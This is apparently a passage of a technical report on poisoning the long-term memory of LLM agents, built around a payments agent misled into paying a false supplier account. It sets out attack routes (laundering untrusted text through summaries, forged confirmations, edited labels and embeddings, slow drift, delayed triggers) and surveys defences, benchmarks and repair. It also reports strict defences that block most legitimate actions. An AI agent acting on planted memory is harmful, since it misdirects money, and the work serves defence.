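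Under Louck's alternative, origin-bound authority, anything derived from content that arrived through an untrusted channel stays untrusted. The scheme uses no weights or threshold. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and everything passed into the call was trusted too.

The false account number would therefore stay untrusted through all three summaries. The agent could pay into that account only if two independent trusted sources confirmed the number or a staff member approved the payment. The approval is valid once, for a specific tool, value and amount, so changing the account number afterwards cancels it.

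Louck supports the argument with a formal model of an agent that writes, retrieves and acts. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, so a program can check every state the agent can reach. When the gate relied on content or lineage links, the program found that the agent could store untrusted text, paraphrase it and then act on it. It also found a violation when the software didn't record an entry's origin as the entry was written. With the full set of rules, it found no violations in 3,270 states. A further machine check found that no single step breaks the safety property, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of entries and sessions.

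The proof assumes that a paraphrase can change an entry's text and lineage link but not its origin label. A real system has to enforce this. If the agent writes a note after reading six entries, one of them untrusted, the software must record that the untrusted entry may have contributed. The safe approach is to treat everything the agent read as a possible contributor, which is roughly what MemLineage does when it gives every parent a weight of 1. Louck accepts that a lineage system with labels that can't be laundered would be an example of origin-bound authority. The criticism is therefore strongest against MemLineage with a fallible judge and a default of "trusted", and weaker against the version in Ouyang and Hou's main test.

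The same applies to Louck's benchmark, which covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | ASR, direct attack | ASR, laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content for trustworthiness | 0% | 68% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% |

The lineage row shows results for Louck's version of the rule, in which summarising removes the link to the source. A follow-up test on three models used a stricter version that refused any action whose lineage was inconclusive. This stopped the attacks through summaries but also blocked every legitimate action with inconclusive lineage, and 74 per cent of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded. Those attacks are the more serious problem for lineage, because the link to the tool is accurate.

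Louck also tested what happens when attackers control the sources that confirm a value. Attacks failed when one source was compromised, but 67 per cent succeeded when two independent sources were. Requiring a third confirmation stopped them. Attacks also failed when the two compromised sources shared an owner or data, because they counted as one source. For the payments company, a supplier register filled from the lookup tool therefore can't independently confirm what the tool returned.

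### Deciding what an entry's source can support

The directory listing is a perfectly good source for what the directory says. In SAFE-Mem, from October 2026, Li and colleagues try to preserve that use while blocking the payment. They give each claim a kind, from weakest to strongest: description, attribute, preference, rule or permission. They also give it an authority, which is the strongest kind its source may establish, and a scope, which is the person or party that authority covers. A claim counts only as the weaker of the first two:

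level = min(kind, authority)

Suppose the listing includes a claim that the company has approved the new account. The claim is worded as a permission, but the software treats it as a description because outside material can't authorise anything. If an employee asks what the directory lists for the supplier, the agent can report the number and the supposed approval. If the employee asks which account the company has approved, the search leaves the claim out. When the agent calls the payment tool, a second check blocks any account number that comes only from descriptions, even if the software misjudged the employee's question. Numbers in the employee's own request are exempt, so the check won't stop an employee who has been tricked into typing in the new number.

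Li and colleagues compared the three designs on 2,999 attacks and 249 genuine requests to remember something. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory.

| Defence | ASR, GPT-5.6-terra | ASR, GPT-4o-mini | Genuine requests remembered, GPT-5.6-terra | Genuine requests remembered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
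| MemLineage | 24.6% | 45.4% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Origin-bound authority, strict version | 2.7% | 2.4% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6% | 6.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

MemLineage does badly here because it guards actions and the test scored answers. The comparison is also unfair to origin-bound authority, because the strict version withholds every entry derived from outside content, whereas Louck's design would let such entries inform answers. A version that guarded only security-relevant values, which is closer to Louck's design, had an attack success rate of 39.4 per cent on GPT-4o-mini.

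When the researchers rewrote the attacks to exploit SAFE-Mem's rules, for example by forging a request to remember the payload, the attack success rate rose by at most 1.4 points on the three models they tried. They chose the rewrites in advance, though, and a persistent attacker might find better ones.

The scope label matters when several users share a memory. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and patient records, a hostile user planted false reasoning that led the agent to draft code for the wrong patient in 72.4 per cent of cases. SAFE-Mem blocked all of this code from running. Without the scope check, 44.4 per cent of the attacks ran.

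### The cost of distrusting too much

A company could stop every laundered payment by refusing to act on memory, but it would also lose the legitimate actions that depend on memory. Any defence that treats more entries as untrusted risks some of the same loss. Cerruti and colleagues tested a filter that kept a permission only if every source it cited had the right to grant one. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5 to 7.3 per cent, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1 to 53.2 per cent, and to 28 per cent in finance tasks. The filter had deleted valid permissions because they also cited a colleague who had no right to grant them.

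Better records of origin can avoid much of this loss. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a gate that requires a recorded user confirmation for risky actions. Without reliable records, the gate stopped all the attacks but in most tests also blocked every legitimate action. With reliable records, it stopped the attacks and let the confirmed actions through. When 20 per cent of the records were missing, the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81.4 per cent. When attackers forged 10 per cent of the confirmations, the attack success rate rose from zero to 8.8 per cent.

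Zhan and colleagues had a model predict the labels automatically. This reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9 per cent to zero and left success on legitimate tasks almost unchanged, at about 40 per cent. The reduction is encouraging, but an agent that fails most of its legitimate tasks would be too unreliable for work such as accounting.

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one of the strictest designs, which has not yet been built. It treats the model itself as an untrusted source, so everything the model writes to memory stays untrusted until the owner approves it. A standing permission, such as one to pay the rent each month, applies only if the model has no untrusted content in its context. The payments agent nearly always has an invoice or a lookup result in its context, so staff would have to approve almost every payment that a standing permission was meant to cover,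 and would probably soon stop reading the requests.

The company can reduce the number of approvals by asking staff to confirm account numbers instead of payments. Once someone has checked a supplier's account number by phone, the software can save it as a separate entry with that person's authority, and later payments to that account need no further approval. Staff then only need to check when a supplier joins or changes banks, which happens far less often than suppliers send invoices. The agent's other notes can stay untrusted, since they don't need to authorise anything.

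### Which attackers each design leaves out

| Design | Compromised tool | Malicious peer agent | Direct access to storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Covered if the company labels the tool's results as external, missed if it labels them trusted | Covered if the company labels the peer's messages as external | Signatures reveal forged or edited entries, but the design assumes that the keys and the host program are safe |
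| Origin-bound authority | Covers an honest tool that repeats untrusted input, but can miss a trusted tool that lies | Leaves out memory that agents share | Assumes that nobody can forge the labels |
| SAFE-Mem | Covered, because tool results can't authorise payments | Covers a hostile user of the same memory, and a peer agent if the company registers it as a separate party | Assumes that nobody can write to the store directly |

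These defences are weakest against direct storage access. Unless the signed record includes the origin labels, someone with the database password can change a label from "external" to "staff", and the gate will let the payment through.

A rollback could also undo the company's decision to revoke the false directory listing. ClawMMU, by Hu and colleagues, would give each source a counter that increases when the owner revokes it. Each summary would record its sources' counters, and the software would compare them with the current values before using the summary. Because the current counters are stored outside the checkpoints, restoring a checkpoint can't reset them.

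Correct labels also don't show that a message is missing. If an attacker drops a manager's instruction to stop a payment, the manager's earlier instruction to make it still has full authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) raises this objection to origin-bound authority and proposes a gate that acts only on the complete sequence of the user's messages, in their original order.

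## Testing whether tampering is noticed and repairing the store

A gate that should block laundered account numbers may still let one through, perhaps because a label is wrong or someone switched off a check. The payments company can test for such failures by tampering with its own agent. Its threat model is finished when every route in the writer table has a test result at each write level an attacker could reach, and a named person has fixed or accepted every change that went unnoticed. The company has to test again whenever it adds a tool or changes the model or memory software.

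### Planting a marked change

The tester works on a copy of the whole system, with a simulated bank in place of the real one. The tester plants one harmless change through each route, choosing something easy to find afterwards, such as an account number that belongs to nobody. The change should look realistic, because a filter might flag an entry just for containing the word "TEST". The tester then records whether the change reached the store, whether a later search retrieved it, whether the agent acted on it, and which check detected it and when.

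The test needs at least two sessions. In the set-up that *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes, the agent writes to memory when a session ends, so a stored entry can't have any effect until the agent reads it in the next session. The tester also has to read the new entries instead of just searching for the planted wording, because memory software may reword the change or split it across several entries.

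Each task also needs a run without the planted change, to show whether the agent would have made the same mistake anyway and how often the checks raise false alarms. The MIMPA experiments did not measure how often their auditing model raised false alarms.

The sheet below gives invented results for the payments agent over 30 simulated days. In this example, the company signs each entry together with its labels and checks the store against a recent anchor before each payment. It doesn't sign embeddings, and the agent pays into any account its memory lists for the supplier.

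| Route | Write level | Planted change | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's directory listing | 1 | New account number | Yes, reworded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lookup tool's description | 1 | Claim that its account numbers are already verified | No | No | No | By a hash comparison, at the start of the next session |
| Link that fills in a staff member's message | 2 | Request to remember a supplier as trusted | No | No | No | No |
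| Procurement agent's hand-off | 2 | Note redirecting maintenance invoices | Yes, word for word | Yes, on day 21 | Yes | No |
| Lookup tool's memory credential | 3 | Account number labelled as coming from staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | By a review of the credential log, after two days |
| Database password | 4 | Edited account number | Yes | Yes | No | By a signature check, after three hours |
| Database password | 4 | Altered embedding on a correction | Yes | No, the search returned the older entry | Yes | No |
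| Permission to restore backups | 4 | Last night's backup | Yes | Yes | No | By an anchor check, after 20 minutes |
| Database password and signing key | 5 | False entry signed as the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The prefilled link did no harm, but no check detected it. The agent happened not to save the request and might save the next one, so the company shouldn't count this as a successful defence. The review of the credential log found the false label only after the money had gone.

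Five of the nine changes led to a wrong payment. Comparing each account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice approved by a person would probably have caught all five, although it wouldn't help with a supplier that has no approved invoices yet.

The payments company can also keep testing its live agent with fixed questions. Xiong and colleagues, who developed MAPLE-Guard, asked their agents which tool suited the current state and recorded how often the agents chose a risky one. The company could ask its agent every night for the account numbers of its 50 largest suppliers and compare the answers with a list kept elsewhere. This could reveal an altered embedding even if every signature is valid.

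### From a stored entry to real harm

*MemSecBench*, published in July 2026, uses the same attack to test whether an agent saves malicious content, whether that content later affects what the agent does, and whether the agent can remove it. Its 310 cases come from office work, daily life, and code and science. In the Write stage, the agent meets malicious content during a task and may save it. In the Execute stage, a user makes an ordinary request that could bring the stored content back. In the Forget stage, a user asks the agent to check its memory for unsafe entries. Execute and Forget start from separate copies of the same poisoned store, so one can't affect the other.

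The researchers tested 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four kinds of memory (the agent's own, Mem0, a version of Mem0 with linked entries, and A-MEM) and three models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5). They counted harm only if it appeared in the records of an outside service, such as a simulated mail server, and not if an agent only planned an action or claimed to have taken it.

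| Stage the attack reached | Average share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The memory software accepted a write | 91.1% |
| The malicious content was in the store | 84.2% |
| A later task retrieved it | 76.1% |
| The agent followed it | 53.7% |
| The full attack caused the intended outside effect | 50.3% |

The biggest drop came when the agent decided whether to follow what it had retrieved, and even then about seven in ten attacks continued. Once an agent followed the content, the harm nearly always happened. Little else is likely to stop an attack by the time of the payment, so a check just before it is well placed.

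The storage figure may be too high for many real agents. In the example case in *MemSecBench*, an attacker hides a rule in a project file, and the user's task then tells the agent to save that rule to long-term memory. An agent that decides for itself what to save might have ignored the rule.

Changing the model alone wouldn't remove the risk. With GPT-5.5, the attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 41.0 per cent on OpenClaw with the linked version of Mem0 to 61.0 per cent on Hermes with ordinary Mem0. The payments company should therefore test the exact combination of model, agent and memory system it uses.

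*MemSecBench* doesn't provide results for much of the company's test sheet. Its attackers can't access the storage directly, so it provides little evidence about levels 3 to 5. None of its seven checkpoints records whether anyone noticed the attack, and in the Forget stage the user has already asked for a security check.

### When every step looks normal

A check can examine each step correctly and still miss an attack that develops over many steps. Researchers including Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. They tested four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers that wait for a particular event, and slow drift. One of the researchers describes the work in an article from The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff.

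Slow drift and backdoor triggers could pass evaluations that looked at individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some agents looked more suspicious at one stage and less suspicious at the next before the attack developed, so a single follow-up check could miss the problem. The article gives no detection rates and doesn't name the models, so it supports testing over longer periods but doesn't show how much longer.

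Suppose the payments agent's notes include a limit on what it may pay without approval, and each weekly summary raises the limit by 5 per cent. A check that compares each summary with the previous one may see nothing odd. After 52 weeks the limit would be more than 12 times as high:

1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6

Comparing each summary with the limit a manager originally approved would reveal the drift within weeks. To test a delayed trigger, the tester has to move the simulated clock forward to the event that sets it off, such as the supplier's first maintenance invoice.

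The order of an agent's actions can also reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up stored facts through a visible tool call. To steal data, the attack needed the agent to look up a fact and then send an email, a sequence that was rare in other sessions. Flagging lookups followed by payments would be useless for the payments agent, which looks up an account before every legitimate payment. The company would do better to search for a new account number followed by a payment without staff confirmation in between.

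### What a small test can show

SENTINEL, the filter designed to stop FARMA's forged records, rejected none of 326 genuine entries. That sounds like a false-alarm rate of zero, but a filter with a low rate could easily get through 326 entries without a mistake. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in n independent entries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a shortcut called the rule of three:

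highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

3 / 326 ≈ 0.92%

0.0092 × 2,000 entries a day ≈ 18 false alarms a day

The test is therefore consistent with anything from no false alarms to about 18 a day. If the filter raised 18 a day and the company faced one real attack in a month of 20 working days, staff would have to check 360 false alarms to find it, and they might well stop checking.

The same reasoning applies to attacks. SENTINEL also stopped all 50 of FARMA's attacks on the health-record agent. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per cent for the true ASR. Researchers usually report a two-sided 95 per cent interval, which allows 2.5 per cent for error at each end and so reaches slightly higher:

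1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 7.1%

An attack success rate of 7 per cent is much more serious if the attacker can keep trying. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 52 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

The company can also use the rule to decide how many tests it needs. To show that an attack succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, it needs about 300 trials without a success. To show that a filter raises no more than one false alarm a day when the agent writes 2,000 entries a day, it needs about 6,000 genuine entries without a false alarm. The agent writes that many in three days, so the company could first run the filter on live entries without blocking any.

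These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble what the agent will face. Running one scripted attack 300 times gives little evidence about any other attack, and no number of trials with today's attacks can set a limit on how often an attacker who changes tactics after failing will succeed.

Small differences between products also call for caution. *MemSecBench* ran 310 cases once on each configuration, which gives a margin of error of up to about 5.6 percentage points either way. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro on OpenClaw, switching from the agent's own memory to A-MEM lowered the attack success rate from 59.0 to 56.5 per cent, which could easily be chance. The model that judged most of the results also disagreed with each of two human reviewers on 8 to 10 per cent of a sample of 500.

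### Stopping payments and finding the first bad write

Suppose the supplier reports a missing payment, and the company finds the wrong account number in the payments agent's memory. The company should first stop all payments and other sensitive actions, including any already queued. It should also pause automatic summaries and sharing between agents, since both could copy the false number into new entries. If the attacker may have a password or key, the company has to replace it immediately, or the attacker can undo the repair. Before changing any entries, the company should copy the store, the logs and the anchors as evidence.

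The investigator next looks for the first bad write, which may be several summaries older than the entry that misled the agent. If the software recorded where each entry came from, the investigator can follow the links back from the bad payment to the original directory listing. Without those records, backups can narrow down the date. With 30 nightly backups, the investigator checks one in the middle for the false number, then does the same in the earlier or later half. Five checks are enough, because 2⁵ is 32. This works only if the number stayed in the store once it arrived. The investigator should also check each backup against an anchor before searching it.

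When it isn't obvious which entry caused the payment, an investigator can replay the task several times, leaving out a different retrieved entry each time. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes one replay per entry, and that each replay has to generate the agent's actions again. This is practical for one bad payment but would take a lot of computation as a constant check. It can also fail if the attacker planted several entries that support one another, because removing any one leaves the others in place. The investigator should therefore also try leaving out everything from one source at a time.

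### Removing false entries without losing genuine ones

After finding the first bad write, the company has to trace everything derived from it. Ding and colleagues say a deleted fact may survive in places such as summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and learned procedures. They cite a benchmark by Jung and colleagues (2026) that tests whether a change to one memory reaches the entries that depend on it. The tested systems scored 3 per cent on one task and 1 per cent on another. The company therefore can't assume that deleting the original entry will correct the monthly supplier file. If it has no lineage records, it should suspect everything the agent wrote in sessions that retrieved a bad entry.

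Suspect entries should go into quarantine, hidden from searches but available to investigators. Deleting them immediately would destroy evidence and possibly genuine information. In *MemSecBench*, when a user asked for a security check, agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3 per cent of the poisoned cases, but kept all the genuine memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5 per cent. They did both in 56.1 per cent.

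The results behind those averages vary widely. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, OpenClaw repaired 93.3 per cent of its poisoned cases and Hermes only 24.0 per cent. Both used the same model and memory software, so the rest of the agent's software evidently matters. The payments company should test repair on its own agent in advance, preferably with a person approving each removal.

Munirathinam, who designed memorywire, built a separate benchmark called PurgeBench to compare ways of cleaning a poisoned store. It plants 30 malicious entries in five classes: direct, laundered, dormant, procedural (false instructions for how to do a task) and entangled (malicious instructions inside otherwise genuine entries). The score combines the share of poison removed (ER), the share of useful memory kept (UR) and resistance to the poison coming back (RR):

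score = [2 × ER × UR / (ER + UR)] × RR

Wiping the store scores zero because it keeps nothing useful, and doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison. A method that removed 80 per cent of the poison, kept 80 per cent of the useful memory and let none of the removed poison return would score 0.80.

The best of seven methods scored 0.64. It removed every entry with an untrusted source label and eliminated four of the five classes. A set of OWASP content detectors scored only 0.036 because they check for signs of injection and leaked secrets, whereas PurgeBench's poison consists of plausible false statements.

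This is good evidence for keeping source labels, but the score depends on those labels being correct. PurgeBench's laundered entries must still have had untrusted labels, or this method would have missed them. The payments agent's monthly supplier file had lost its link to the directory, so the same method would leave the false account in place. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the software, and acknowledges that the result is a self-evaluation.

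No automatic method repaired entries in the entangled class without also destroying genuine information. The procurement agent's January hand-off is one of these entries. It contains correct details of a paper order and a false note about maintenance invoices, so deleting the entry to remove the false note would also delete the order details.

Memorywire's recovery tool quarantines such entries for a person to review. It can preview changes before making them, and its deletions are reversible by default. Munirathinam suggests that future software could remove only the malicious passage. Until then, someone at the payments company would have to rewrite the hand-off from the original order. The tool finds these entries partly by looking for instructions, so it could miss a false account number presented as fact.

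### Restoring the store and checking outside effects

The company could restore the last backup from before the first bad write, but it would lose every entry saved since. If the bad write is five days old, that is 10,000 entries, nearly all genuine. It would be better to start from the clean backup, add back the later entries that passed the investigation, and then rebuild summaries and embeddings from those. The restored store also needs current approvals and records of completed payments, since an old copy could lead the agent to pay an invoice twice.

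Few researchers have tested this part of the process. In June 2026, Ding and colleagues found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, or about 6 per cent. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but they had looked specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count is unlikely to be the result of overlooking the subject. *MemSecBench*, which appeared the following month, measures repair, but only of the memory store.

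Ding and colleagues also point out that some of the 27 works are about restoring stored facts, some about reversing a partly finished task, and some about trying to undo effects outside the system. Work on outside effects is the rarest, but those effects matter most to the payments company because correcting its memory won't bring the money back.

The company therefore has to list every payment that relied on a quarantined entry and compare the list with the bank's records. For each wrong payment, it should tell the supplier what happened and ask the bank to recall the money. It should also check which messages the agent sent, what other agents saved from them, and whether anyone approved a contract or changed a permission because of the false information.

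Before payments resume, the tester should repeat the attack on a copy of the repaired system to confirm that a check now stops it, and ask about the supplier in several different ways. Ding and colleagues describe research by Shah and colleagues (2026) in which supposedly forgotten information came back when a question used another name for it or required several steps of reasoning. Similarly, the payments agent might give the right account when asked using the supplier's name, but give the criminals' account when an invoice arrives under the supplier's trading name.
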